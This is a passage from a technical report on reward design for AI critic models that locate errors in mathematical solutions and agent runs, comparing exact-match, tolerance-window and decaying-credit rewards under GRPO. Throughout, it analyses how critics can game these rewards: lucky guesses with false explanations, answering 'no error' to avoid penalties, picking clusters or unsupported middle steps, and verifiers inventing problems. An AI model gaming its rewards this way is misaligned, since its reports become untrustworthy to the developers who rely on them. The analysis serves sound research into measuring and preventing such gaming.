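The rule compares only the final number, so a critic can earn full reward with a false explanation, most simply by luck. A critic that picked steps at random in the faulty OlympiadBench solutions would get at least one right in about 61% of its groups of eight, and GRPO would reinforce whatever explanation came with the correct guess.

Yeadon and colleagues estimated how much luck contributes to the score by keeping each model's decision on whether a solution was faulty but placing the claimed error at a random step. Their correction for chance reduces the average score from 0.26 to 0.20, which implies that random placement alone would have scored about 0.08, nearly a third of the observed average.

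A critic can also find a suspicious step but misidentify what is wrong with it. DeepCritic's published critique of the 2⁸ solution is close to an example. It places the error at step 4, which gives two different remainders for 2⁵. But its explanation marks the calculations up to 2⁷ as correct and marks only the value 3 for 2⁸ as wrong, which is the solution's conclusion in step 5. If the reference had been step 4, this critique would have received the full reward without mentioning the contradiction.

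False claims of this kind are common enough to matter. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model listed the errors in partial solutions that went on to reach a wrong answer. A second model, which could see the right answer, checked each listed error and judged between 73% and 81% of them to be real, depending on how badly the solution had gone wrong. The experiment did not record how often a false explanation came with a correct index, which is the figure most useful to a developer using exact match.

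The nearest evidence for critics trained with the exact-match reward is indirect. Yang and colleagues gave DeepCritic's critiques to the models that had written the solutions and asked them to revise the solutions DeepCritic had rejected. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 74.0% to 77.2%. With critiques from the untrained model, it fell to 72.2%. The trained critic's explanations may well have helped, but a model can also improve because it gets a second attempt at problems it got wrong. A comparison in which the models received only the step number would have separated these effects.

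Existing data would often allow a stricter check. Wu and colleagues had their experts' written reasons, but they selected critiques for supervised training by whether the index was right, without comparing the reasons. The full form of one benchmark in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) requires an explanation and a correction, but the researchers scored only the step. Comparing explanations requires a person or another model, which is far more work than comparing two numbers.

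### A preference for common positions

First errors tend to come early in a solution. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that, on average, the first error came after 34% of the steps. In 12% of the solutions, the first step was wrong.

A critic can use this pattern to raise its reward. Suppose steps 2 and 6 look equally suspicious, but in the training data the error is three times as likely to be at step 2 as at step 6. The critic should put the probabilities at 0.75 and 0.25 and answer 2. This is sound as long as new solutions resemble the training data, but it produces mistakes if they come from a model that writes longer introductions or are divided into steps differently. The habit is hard to notice on a test set with the same bias, because it improves the score there.

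No published measurement shows how strong this preference becomes under the exact-match reward. Yang and colleagues report how the reference errors are distributed over the steps in their training data, but not how the trained critic's answers are distributed. Yeadon and colleagues found that, across their eight models, 15% of the answers on faulty solutions named a step before the first error, 21% named a step after it, and 38% missed the error entirely. A developer could compute the same shares before and after training, and a rise in early answers would suggest a learned preference. Another test is to add a few harmless steps at the beginning of a solution, which raises the correct index by the number of steps added. A critic that found the error will raise its answer by the same amount.

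### Silence about later errors

Suppose a solution contains independent errors at steps 3 and 7. A critique that reports only step 3 scores 1, and so does one that answers 3 but also explains the error at step 7. A critique that finds only the error at step 7 scores 0, even though that error is real and may be more important. A critic therefore gains nothing by reading past the first error, and DeepCritic is instructed to stop there.

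Finding the first wrong step is enough for some uses, such as when a writer plans to redo everything after the first mistake, but other uses require more information. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, a student model is given the full list of errors the critic found, keeps its solution up to the last one, and rewrites only what follows. When the researchers replaced that list with only the correct answer, the student's average score after training fell by 5.9 points. *ExComm* (2026) uses a critic to examine the work of AI agents and identify both the step where an error occurs and any later step that corrects it, because an error the agent has already corrected needs no further action.

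A reward that scores the critic's label for every step can also cover later errors. *AgentProcessBench* used such a reward to train a critic with GRPO on 800 labelled records of agents at work. On 200 other records, the share of steps the critic labelled correctly rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. This reward also gives partial credit, so fewer GRPO groups end with equal scores. But it needs a reference label for every step, and the labels after the first error again depend on how the annotators treat inherited mistakes.

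## Tolerance windows and credit that falls with distance

Under exact match, a claim one step away from the reference error earns as little as a claim ten steps away. This is harsh if a mistake extends over two steps, or if another way of dividing the solution would have moved the reference index by one. A developer can soften the rule by giving credit for near misses. Let d be the claimed index minus the reference index, and n the number of steps in the output. Four rules of this kind are:

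- tolerance window: reward = 1 if |d| ≤ w, and 0 otherwise
- exponential decay: reward = λ^|d|, with λ between 0 and 1
- Gaussian credit: reward = exp(−d²/2σ²)
- linear credit: reward = 1 − |d|/(n − 1)

The credit falls at very different speeds:

| Steps away from the reference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, w = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
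| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.0003 |
| Linear, n = 8 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.429 |

Wu and colleagues trained their critic, OPV, with a reward that decays exponentially with distance from the reference error, because exact match gives sparse rewards on hard solutions. The decay applies only when the verdict is right, since a wrong verdict earns −1. They do not give the value of λ.

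Zhang and colleagues chose the Gaussian, with σ = 1, for AgenTracer-8B, a critic that looks for the decisive error in a failed run by AI agents. They argue that partial credit makes the reward landscape smoother and so stabilises training. A critic that moves its claim from three steps away to two gets a slightly higher reward, whereas exact match would give both claims zero. This step score makes up half of the reward, and the other half is for naming the agent responsible.

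Wu and colleagues also use a one-step window, but only to test critics. Linear credit serves here as a comparison. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the paper on Scout, addresses sparse rewards by adding a reward for the right verdict instead of credit based on distance.

All four rules ignore what the nearby step contains. In the cosine solution, where the reference error is at step 2, a critic earns the same credit for claiming step 1 as for claiming step 3. Step 3 uses the false value from step 2, but step 1 is correct and unrelated to the mistake.

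### Guesses move towards clusters

Take again the eight-step solution in which an unsure critic gives step 2 a probability of 0.30 and steps 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.18. The expected rewards for three possible answers are:

| Rule | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Step 2 |
| Window, w = 1 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.60 | Step 6 |
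| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | Step 6 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 | Step 6 |
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.74 | Step 5 |

Guessing step 6 also earns expected credit from the chance that the error is at a nearby step, while guessing step 2 earns almost none this way. Near-miss credit therefore encourages a critic to guess within a cluster of plausible steps, even if a single step elsewhere is more likely to be the error.

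Under linear credit, the critic's best claim is always the median of its probability distribution over steps. Moving a claim one step later brings it closer to every possible error after the current step and takes it further from all the others, so the move raises expected credit as long as more than half of the probability lies after the current step. Here 60% lies at step 5 or later, but only 40% at step 6 or later, so the best claim is step 5.

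Whether this is an improvement depends on how people use the claim. A reader who checks the named step and its two neighbours would find the error 60% of the time if the critic names step 6, and 35% of the time if it names step 2. But suppose a program keeps everything before the named step and has a model rewrite the rest. If the critic names step 6 and the error is in step 5, the program keeps the error.

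The parameter value matters as much as the shape of the curve. In this example, exponential decay favours step 2 if λ is below about 0.25, step 6 if it is between 0.25 and 0.65, and step 5 if it is higher. The Gaussian favours the same three steps, switching between them at σ of about 0.6 and 1.6. Without the value of λ, readers cannot tell which of these choices OPV's reward encouraged.

A critic can even get a higher expected reward by naming a step to which it assigns no probability of error. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to the error being in step 3 and 0.5 to it being in step 5. With a one-step window, the answer "4" always gets full reward, while "3" and "5" each get 0.5 on average. With the Gaussian and σ = 1, "4" gets 0.61, while "3" and "5" each get 0.57 on average.

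Exponential decay avoids this problem. The answer "4" earns λ, and an honest guess earns (1 + λ²)/2, which is larger for λ below 1. More generally, a step the critic gives zero probability can never be the best answer under exponential decay, because at least one of its neighbours has a higher expected reward. This is a good reason to prefer exponential decay to the Gaussian, though Wu and colleagues do not mention it.

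### What a random guess earns

A window also makes a random guess more likely to earn the reward. In an output of n steps, a window of w steps on each side raises the chance from 1/n to as much as (2w + 1)/n. The increase is smaller if the reference is so close to the start or end that part of the window falls outside the output.

| Steps in the output | Exact match | One-step window |
|---|---|---|
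| 3 | 33% | up to 100% |
| 8 | 12.5% | up to 37.5% |
| 30 | 3.3% | up to 10% |

A fixed window is therefore much more lenient on short outputs. In a three-step solution, a critic that always names the middle step gets full reward, even if it hasn't read the solution. Solutions in OPV-Bench, the test set that Wu and colleagues built, have about seven steps, so a random guess lands within one step of the error up to 43% of the time.

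Decaying credit has a similar effect. Over all distances in both directions, the credit sums to 3 for exponential decay with λ = 0.5 and about 2.5 for the Gaussian with σ = 1. A random guess in a long output therefore earns about 3/n or 2.5/n on average, close to the 3/n of a one-step window.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a wide window can inflate a result. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and changed one operator or number in the reasoning. A model scored the solution token by token, and the researchers took the sharpest fall in score as the claimed location. The model based on Llama 3.1 8B located 65.8% of the changes to within one token, 53.7 percentage points above chance. A version that scored the text in blocks of 15 tokens reached 86.1%,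 where chance would give 56%.

The largest possible gain over chance is also smaller when the chance score is high. Dividing each gain by that maximum gives 0.61 for the one-token result and 0.68 for the 15-token blocks. The 15-token blocks still score slightly higher, but the difference is much smaller than between the raw scores.

Subtracting the chance level helps readers of a benchmark, but it doesn't affect how a critic trains with GRPO. All the critiques in a group are of the same solution, so the subtraction lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. If all eight critiques of a three-step solution name the middle step, they all get a reward of 1 wherever the error is, and the critic gets no training signal about which step is wrong. A developer could avoid this by using exact match on short outputs and a window only on longer ones.

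Under linear credit, a critic that cannot locate errors can still raise its average score by answering near the middle of the solution. If every step of an eight-step solution is equally likely to be wrong, linear credit gives an average of 0.71 for answering step 4 or 5 and 0.50 for step 1 or 8, while exact match gives the same average for any step. Training with linear credit can therefore teach the critic to answer near the middle before it has learned to find any errors.

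### Near misses after normalisation

Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, the value of a near miss depends on the other critiques. Suppose the reference error is step 6 of 8. One critique names step 6, three name a neighbouring step and four name step 2. The advantages are:

| Rule | Exact hit | One step off | Four steps off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
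| Window, w = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 2.05 | 0.49 | −0.88 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1.74 | 0.68 | −0.95 |
| Linear | 1.44 | 0.83 | −0.98 |

In a mixed group like this one, the graded rules encourage near misses, but less than the exact hit, as intended. The tolerance window gives steps 5 and 6 the same credit, so it doesn't push the critic from step 5 to step 6.

If a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages. Suppose seven critiques are four steps off and one is three steps off. With λ = 0.5, the seven get a reward of 0.063 and the other gets 0.125, but the closer one gets the same advantage as a lone exact hit, 2.65. Training then strongly reinforces a critique that is three steps away from the error and probably explains something else. If one critique is exactly right and the other seven are one step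 off, the near misses get an advantage of −0.38, the same as complete failures would.

This weakens the argument that distance credit fixes sparse rewards. Distance credit produces a signal in many groups where exact match gives none. But in a group of distant guesses, that signal mostly reflects which guess happened to fall closest, and GRPO amplifies it to full strength.

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the grading. The critique three steps off would then get an advantage of about 0.05, compared with 0.82 for an exact hit among seven critiques four steps off. Another option is to set the credit to zero beyond two or three steps, so that groups of distant guesses produce no update.

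AgenTracer's reward partly protects against this effect. If half of the eight critiques in a group name the right agent, the agent score accounts for most of the standard deviation, and being three steps off instead of four adds only about 0.02 to the advantage. The protection disappears if all eight critiques name the same agent.

### OPV at three levels of strictness

Wu and colleagues scored critics on OPV-Bench at the same three levels as on ProcessBench: finding the exact step, coming within one step, and reporting any error. At all three levels, the critic had to report no error on a correct solution. They again used each critic's most common answer out of eight.

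The first three columns below give the published accuracy on OPV-Bench for critics without a reference solution. The last two cover only the 1,080 faulty solutions and are derived from the detailed results in the paper's appendix.

| Critic | Exact step | Within one step | Any error | Exact step, faulty only | Within one step, faulty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B | 71.9% | 78.2% | 83.1% | 63% | 75% |
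| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.7% | 65.0% | 69.4% | 30% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.9% | 66.8% | 75.6% | 42% | 60% |

The tolerance changes the ranking. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model from which Wu and colleagues trained OPV, scores higher than gpt-oss-120b on exact accuracy but lower when a neighbouring step also counts as correct.

As the last two columns show, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B leads because it accepts about 93% of correct solutions, compared with 74% for gpt-oss-120b. On faulty solutions, gpt-oss-120b names the exact step more often and is also much more likely to be off by one. Developers comparing critics on location should therefore look at faulty solutions separately, whatever the tolerance.

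OPV leads at every level, but its reward may deserve little of the credit. Its training also included supervised learning on critiques that named the right step, and Wu and colleagues tested a version that had skipped the reinforcement learning. This table compares the two versions, again using figures calculated from the appendix:

| OPV-Bench result | Without reference solutions | With reference solutions |
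|---|---|---|
| Exact step, faulty solutions | 62.3% → 62.5% | 77.0% → 79.4% |
| Within one step, faulty solutions | 73.5% → 75.1% | 85.7% → 88.2% |
| "No error", correct solutions | 75.4% → 81.3% | 75.9% → 78.6% |

Without reference solutions, reinforcement learning hardly changed how often the critic found the exact step. Most of the improvement came from accepting more correct solutions, which depends on the reward for the verdict. The share of claims within one step rose slightly more than the share of exact ones, as expected if near misses receive credit, but the difference is only about 15 solutions. With reference solutions, both shares rose by about 2.4 points.

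The reinforcement learning lasted only 80 steps and the critic was already good at the start, so near-miss credit might help a weaker critic more. Wu and colleagues did not train a version with an exact-match reward in the main experiments or the appendix.

### AgenTracer and the search for decisive errors

Locating the decisive error in an agent's run is much harder. Zhang and colleagues tested the critic AgenTracer-8B on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs with one part for hand-crafted systems and another for automatically generated ones. Only the exact step counted as correct, although the critic had earned partial credit in training.

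When AgenTracer-8B also received the right answer to the agents' task, it found the decisive step in 20.68% of the hand-crafted runs and 42.86% of the automated ones. Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, found it in 1.72% and 3.97%. Without the right answer, AgenTracer-8B again scored 20.68% on the hand-crafted runs but fell to 37.30% on the automated ones, slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4 at 38.83%.

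AgenTracer-8B improves greatly on its starting model, but its lead over other models is small. The percentages for the hand-crafted part are consistent with a set of 58 runs. If the set is that size, AgenTracer-8B's lead there over Claude Sonnet 4 is two runs when the models are given the right answer (Claude scored 17.24%) and one run when they are not (18.97%).

On new runs labelled by the same methods as its training data, and with access to the right answer, AgenTracer-8B found the exact error step in 18.9% of coding runs, 57.6% of mathematics runs and 36.2% of general agent tasks. The starting model scored 2.4%, 9.5% and 13.5%.

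These results do not show how much the Gaussian contributed, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with an exact-match reward in the paper or its appendices. They also do not report how often the critic came within one or two steps, which would show whether the partial credit had taught it to aim at clusters.

Much of the training signal early on may have come from the score for naming the agent. Before training, Qwen3-8B named the right agent in 42% of the hand-crafted runs and 59% of the automated ones, so many groups would have contained both right and wrong answers. The Gaussian is also narrow for long runs, since a claim three steps off gets about 1% of the full step credit.

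Scoring the agent and the step separately can also reward inconsistent answers. Suppose a critic gives a probability of 0.4 to step 5, taken by a coding agent, and 0.3 each to steps 7 and 9, both taken by a web agent. The best step to name is 5, but the best agent to name is the web agent. Naming both has an expected reward of 0.52, more than any consistent answer, even though the web agent did not take step 5. A scoring program could prevent this by giving no reward when the named agent did not take the named step.

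### When the next step is not the nearest cause

Distance between step numbers can be a poor measure of how closely two steps in an agent's run are related. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that retrieves outdated data at step 2. Other agents use the data at steps 6, 9 and 13, and the contradiction becomes visible at step 18. Step 3 is next to the error but may have nothing to do with it, while step 6 uses the bad data directly. Gaussian credit with σ = 1 would give 0.61 for naming step 3 and almost nothing for naming step 6.

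GraphTracer records which pieces of information each agent used and connects them in a graph. The critic must name the source of the error and the path the error took to the final answer. Half of the reward depends on naming a correct source. The other half is exp(−d/σ), where d is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn the claimed path into the reference path. With σ = 1, each edit reduces the remaining path credit by about 63%.

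The best results came with σ between about 1.0 and 1.5. Removing the path reward hurt performance more than removing the source reward, which supports giving credit for the path but does not show that partial credit works better than requiring the exact path. With the right answer supplied, GraphTracer-8B reached 28.63% and 49.97% step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When. These figures warrant caution because the paper's main reported gains over Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 match AgenTracer's to the second decimal.

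### Newer results on agent failures

Some of the errors on Who&When may come from the benchmark itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined its 184 runs and concluded that a developer could not reliably identify the decisive step in at least 21% of them. The records contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and context they received. Rewarding a critic for matching such labels would partly train it to guess, and giving credit for neighbouring steps would not supply the missing information.

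Chen and colleagues built the TraceElephant benchmark from 220 failed runs with complete records. A model that could search the records and had the right answer to the task found the decisive step in 30.3% of cases. This rose to 33.3% when it could also rerun the agents from a suspected step to test its guess. With only the agents' outputs, accuracy was about 17%. More complete records therefore improved accuracy more than being able to rerun the agents did.

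Their labelling rule also creates near misses unrelated to step boundaries. If an agent invents a fact and a checking agent two steps later should have caught it, the reference error is the checker's step, because the run could still have recovered until then. A critic that names the invented fact has found a real mistake two steps from the reference. The critic would score 0 with a one-step window, 0.14 with AgenTracer's Gaussian and 0.25 with exponential decay at λ = 0.5.

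*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that a model assigns to an agent's actions before and after reinforcement learning. An action scores highly if the later version of the model gives it a much higher probability than the earlier one. The method names the step with the lowest score as the decisive error. On the hand-crafted part of Who&When, where only the exact step counted, it came close to AgenTracer without a localisation reward or any other training in finding errors.

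## How the location score is combined with the verdict

When an output may be correct, a critic has to decide whether to report an error as well as where it is. The localisation reward affects both decisions. Reporting "no error" earns full reward whenever the output is correct, while reporting an error in the wrong place may earn nothing. A critic that is bad at locating errors can therefore raise its average reward by reporting fewer of them.

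### How sure a critic must be before it reports an error

Let p be the critic's probability that the output contains an error. Let m be the location score it can expect, if there is an error, for naming its best guess. Under exact match, with −1 for "no error", the expected rewards are:

- for "no error": 1 − p
- for naming a step: p × m

Naming a step is the better choice if pm > 1 − p, which gives a threshold:

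p > 1/(1 + m)

For m = 0.30, the threshold is 0.77. If a critic assigns a 70% probability to a solution being wrong, naming a step scores 0.21 on average and answering "no error" scores 0.30, so training pushes the critic to pass a solution that it rates as probably wrong.

If the reward depends only on the verdict, reporting an error earns p on average and the threshold is 0.5. Other designs lie in between. Let v be the share of the reward that depends on the verdict, with the rest depending on location, and let "no error" earn both parts when the output is correct. The threshold is then:

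p > 1/(1 + v + (1 − v)m)

| Reward | m = 0.05 | m = 0.30 | m = 0.60 | m = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (v = 0) | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 30% for the verdict | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 50% for the verdict | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Verdict only (v = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The choice of reward matters most for critics that locate errors badly. Credit for near misses also lowers the threshold, because it raises m.

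The threshold falls as a critic improves. This may explain why DeepCritic, which Yang and colleagues trained with exact match, rejected more correct solutions on the harder ProcessBench subsets after reinforcement learning. If m rose in line with DeepCritic's accuracy on faulty OlympiadBench solutions, the threshold on that subset fell from 0.75 to 0.66. Before reinforcement learning, DeepCritic may also have reported errors less often than would have maximized its reward.

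These thresholds maximise the average reward, but GRPO also gives extra weight to rare hits. For a critic that reports an error in half of its attempts, with m = 0.30 and large groups, this lowers the threshold from 0.77 to about 0.70 under exact match, and from 0.61 to about 0.53 when the verdict counts for half.

### OPV's penalty for a wrong verdict

The reward that Wu and colleagues used for OPV gives distance-based credit only when the verdict is right. A correct "no error" earns 1, and a wrong verdict earns −1. Without the separate rule for wrong verdicts, a critic that answered "no error" when step 0 was wrong would earn credit for a near miss, because "no error" is encoded as location −1.

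The expected rewards are now:

- for "no error": (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- for naming a step: pm − (1 − p)

Naming a step is better if p > 2/(3 + m), which is 0.61 for m = 0.30. This is the same threshold as for an even mix of verdict and location, and the two rewards are in fact equivalent:

OPV reward = 2 × (even mix) − 1

A wrong verdict earns 0 in the mix and −1 in OPV. A correct "no error" verdict earns 1 in both. A correctly reported error with location score s earns (1 + s)/2 in the mix and s in OPV. The OPV reward is therefore always twice the mix reward minus 1. This rescaling does not affect the advantages in GRPO or in DAPO, the variant that Wu and colleagues used. The −1 in OPV makes the verdict count for half of the reward, as it does in the mix.

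### When it is best to report nothing

Published results for general models show how strong the incentive to pass everything can be. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six models, without special training, on 600 records of AI agents fixing software. Of these, 306 contained a mistake and 294 did not. The published accuracies are enough to work out what each model would have earned on average under three rewards:

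| Critic | Exact match | Even mix | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Under exact match, all six models would have earned less than a critic that never reports an error. The three models in the table also rank in the opposite order under exact match and under the verdict-only reward. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs and 55% of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% and 17%. GPT-5.5 named the right step in only 22% of the faulty runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 7%, but flagging fewer runs helps Claude Opus 4.6 under exact match.

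A critic that started training at this level with an exact-match reward could quickly raise its reward by reporting no errors. Once it did this in every attempt, all attempts in a group would get the same reward, and GRPO would have no signal to make it report errors again. Supervised training beforehand reduces this risk by raising m.

### The share of faulty outputs in the training data

The probability p depends on how common errors are in the training data as well as on what the critic notices in the output. Let q be the share of faulty outputs. Suppose the critic notices signs of trouble that are r times as common in faulty outputs as in correct ones. Bayes' rule gives:

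p/(1 − p) = r × q/(1 − q)

Under exact match, reporting an error is then worthwhile if r > (1 − q)/(qm). For m = 0.30, the required strength of evidence is:

| Faulty outputs in training | Exact match | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | r > 10 | r > 3 |
| 50% | r > 3.3 | r > 1 |
| 77% | r > 1 | r > 0.3 |

A developer can therefore offset a strict location rule by training on a larger share of faulty outputs. If 77% of the outputs are faulty, exact match requires the same evidence as a verdict-only reward on balanced data. However, the share has to be adjusted as m changes during training.

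A critic may keep doing this after training. Suppose it learned on balanced data to report an error whenever r is above 1. If only 10% of the outputs it later checks are faulty, it will flag some that have little more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the decision by training AgenTracer only on failed runs. Their reward multiplies a format check by the combined score for the step and the agent, and has no option for "no error". The critic always names a step, so a developer needs another way to find out which runs failed.

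### Adding verdict credit or withholding it

When an output contains an error, a critic that names the right step necessarily has the right verdict too. The designs differ in how they score a critic that gives the right verdict but names the wrong step. Multiplying the verdict and location scores gives this critic zero, as exact match does, while adding them still gives it credit for the verdict.

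Suppose a group contains eight critiques of one faulty output. One names the right step, four name a wrong step and three answer "no error". With exact match as the location score, the advantages are:

| Reward | Right step | Wrong step | "No error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 30% for the verdict | 2.36 | 0.08 | −0.90 |
| 50% for the verdict | 1.89 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
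| Verdict only | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 |

Exact match gives a misplaced error the same score as a missed error. The larger the verdict's share of the combined score, the more training encourages critiques that flag the output as faulty but put the error in the wrong place, along with any false explanations in those critiques.

The reward for Scout, the critic in *Locating Hidden Failures*, adds a verdict term to a product. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a faulty run:

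reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a correct run, the product is replaced by 1 if Scout labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

According to the paper, simpler ways of combining R_c and R_i fail. Averaging them would give 0.5 to a critic that labels every step of a faulty run as correct, although it has caught no mistakes. Multiplying them gives that critic zero, but the product alone is zero in every attempt until the critic catches at least one mistake, so the verdict term provides a signal until then.

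Suppose a critic, on a faulty run, would leave 95% of the correct steps alone and catch 40% of the incorrect ones. With averaged shares, it should report errors only if p is above 0.85. Using the product lowers this threshold to 0.72, and adding the verdict term lowers it to 0.64. The training data is fairly balanced, with 1,088 runs that contain errors and 1,328 that don't. The paper does not compare Scout with a version trained on another reward, so the benefit of the verdict term is untested.

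Several 2026 papers compare added and gated rewards, where a gated reward gives the secondary credit only if the main condition holds. They trained models to solve problems, not to criticise solutions:

- *H²R* (2026) used a bonus for good reasoning steps in mathematics. Accuracy was 45.65% when only correct answers could earn the bonus, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with no gate. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers still had high scores for their steps.
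- *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a correctness check with a second model that could recognise cheating. Adding and multiplying worked about equally well for fixing bugs. Multiplying worked much better on a coding task where cheating was easy, because the added version still rewarded cheats.
- *VeriGate* (2026) found that adding the outcome reward to every step was less effective than a gated design.
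- *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying and gating are equivalent when the main reward is 0 or 1. With continuous rewards, a hard cut-off made training unstable.

The accuracies in *H²R* would fit a test set of 46 problems. If so, the gate improved the result by only three problems. Still, the papers broadly agree that unconditional credit is risky when a model can earn it without doing the main task. The verdict is easier for a critic to get right than the locations, which is a reason not to give it a large separate share of the score.

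*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the main drawback of gating, which is that a strict gate leaves a model with no signal at the start if the model almost never meets the main condition. A critic that rarely finds the right step has this problem. A developer could begin with a large verdict share and reduce it as the critic improves, though none of these papers tested such a schedule on critics.

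### Rewarding only the verdict

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and criticise each step as it went. The critique reward was 1 if the last critique correctly judged whether the final answer was right, and 0 otherwise. GRPO applied the resulting advantage to the text of all the critiques, so the earlier critiques were trained without labels of their own.

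The model trained with the critique reward detected 42.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 21.2% for a version trained without it, but it accepted 89.8% of its right answers, down from 95.7%. It also caught 57.3% of the wrong steps, up from 31.6%, and the harmonic mean of its accuracies on right and wrong steps rose from 46.4 to 67.4.

Much of this gain came from flagging more steps. The share of steps that the model marked as wrong rose from 11% to 23%, while about 19% were actually wrong. According to the published counts, 57% of the flagged steps were actually wrong without the critique reward and 49% with it. Each version judged its own solutions, so they were not judging the same steps, but the result fits what one would expect from a reward that ignores location.

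The step labels came from another model, GPT-5-mini, and the choice of labeler affects the results. On AIME 2024 problems, GPT-5-mini judged 19.2% of the steps wrong, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 judged only 10.1% wrong. The trained critic flagged 24.3% of the steps, and only about a quarter of those flags were right by Claude's labels. Xu and colleagues take the similar shares of flagged and wrong steps as a sign that the critic was not exploiting the reward, but similar shares do not show that it flagged the right steps.

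*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) advises against training step-by-step judgement on outcomes alone, because such a reward is "blind to reasons" and gives no signal once every verdict is correct. Its evidence is narrow because the tasks used formal permit-and-forbid rules, no model was larger than 4 billion parameters, and the outcome-only result came from a single run. Fan and colleagues' results suggest the same risk for weaker starting models, but not for strong ones.

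### Checking reported errors without reference locations

A developer without reference locations can still check whether the errors a critic reports are real. Shao and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath-V2, after finding that a reward for the overall score allowed their proof verifier to invent problems. Experts graded the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades by checking whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The new reward was a product:

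reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × meta-verifier's grade

Proof scores are also 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier that gives the right score but invents its reasons now earns little or nothing.

If a proof is either sound or fatally flawed, and an analysis that reports no problems passes the check, the threshold is again 1/(1 + m), where m is the expected grade for the problems reported in a flawed proof. This grade is probably higher than under exact match, because any real problem that justifies the score can count, even if no annotator recorded it. With m = 0.85, the threshold would be 0.54.

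The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were no less accurate. But the grades came from the meta-verifier, whose grades were also part of the training reward. The verifier may have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly but experts would not accept, so new expert grades would be stronger evidence.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) completely separates finding possible errors from judging them. In its method, OSVerify, one component searches the whole solution and progressively smaller parts of it for possible errors, and a validator then judges whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On research-level problems, the same model was much better at judging a proposed error than a whole solution, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 instead of 0.68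 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The researchers trained the validator with GRPO. For valid solutions, they labelled every proposed error as false or minor. For invalid solutions, they gave an untrained copy of the validator the reference answer and had it judge each proposed error five times. They used the proposals it rated serious at least three times as positive examples and discarded the rest. The labels therefore depend on a model's judgement, but no one had to mark where the errors were.

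OSVerify also removes the reporting threshold from the reward. The validator judges each proposed error several times, and the method rejects a solution if the share of "serious" judgements for any error reaches a cut-off. The developer sets this cut-off to limit how many valid solutions the method rejects, because a long search creates many chances for a false alarm. If the validator had an independent 2% chance of wrongly confirming each proposed error, the method would reject a valid solution with 20 proposed errors about a third of the time.

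With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, gpt-oss-120b rejected these shares of invalid ones:

| Method | Putnam100 | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify, untrained validator | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Most of the improvement on H2V and FirstProof-Eval came from separating the search from the check, but training the validator added a lot on Putnam100. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs from the benchmark results. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the cut-off from a separate sample, and the share of valid solutions lost could be higher than planned.

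## Measuring overlap between marked passages

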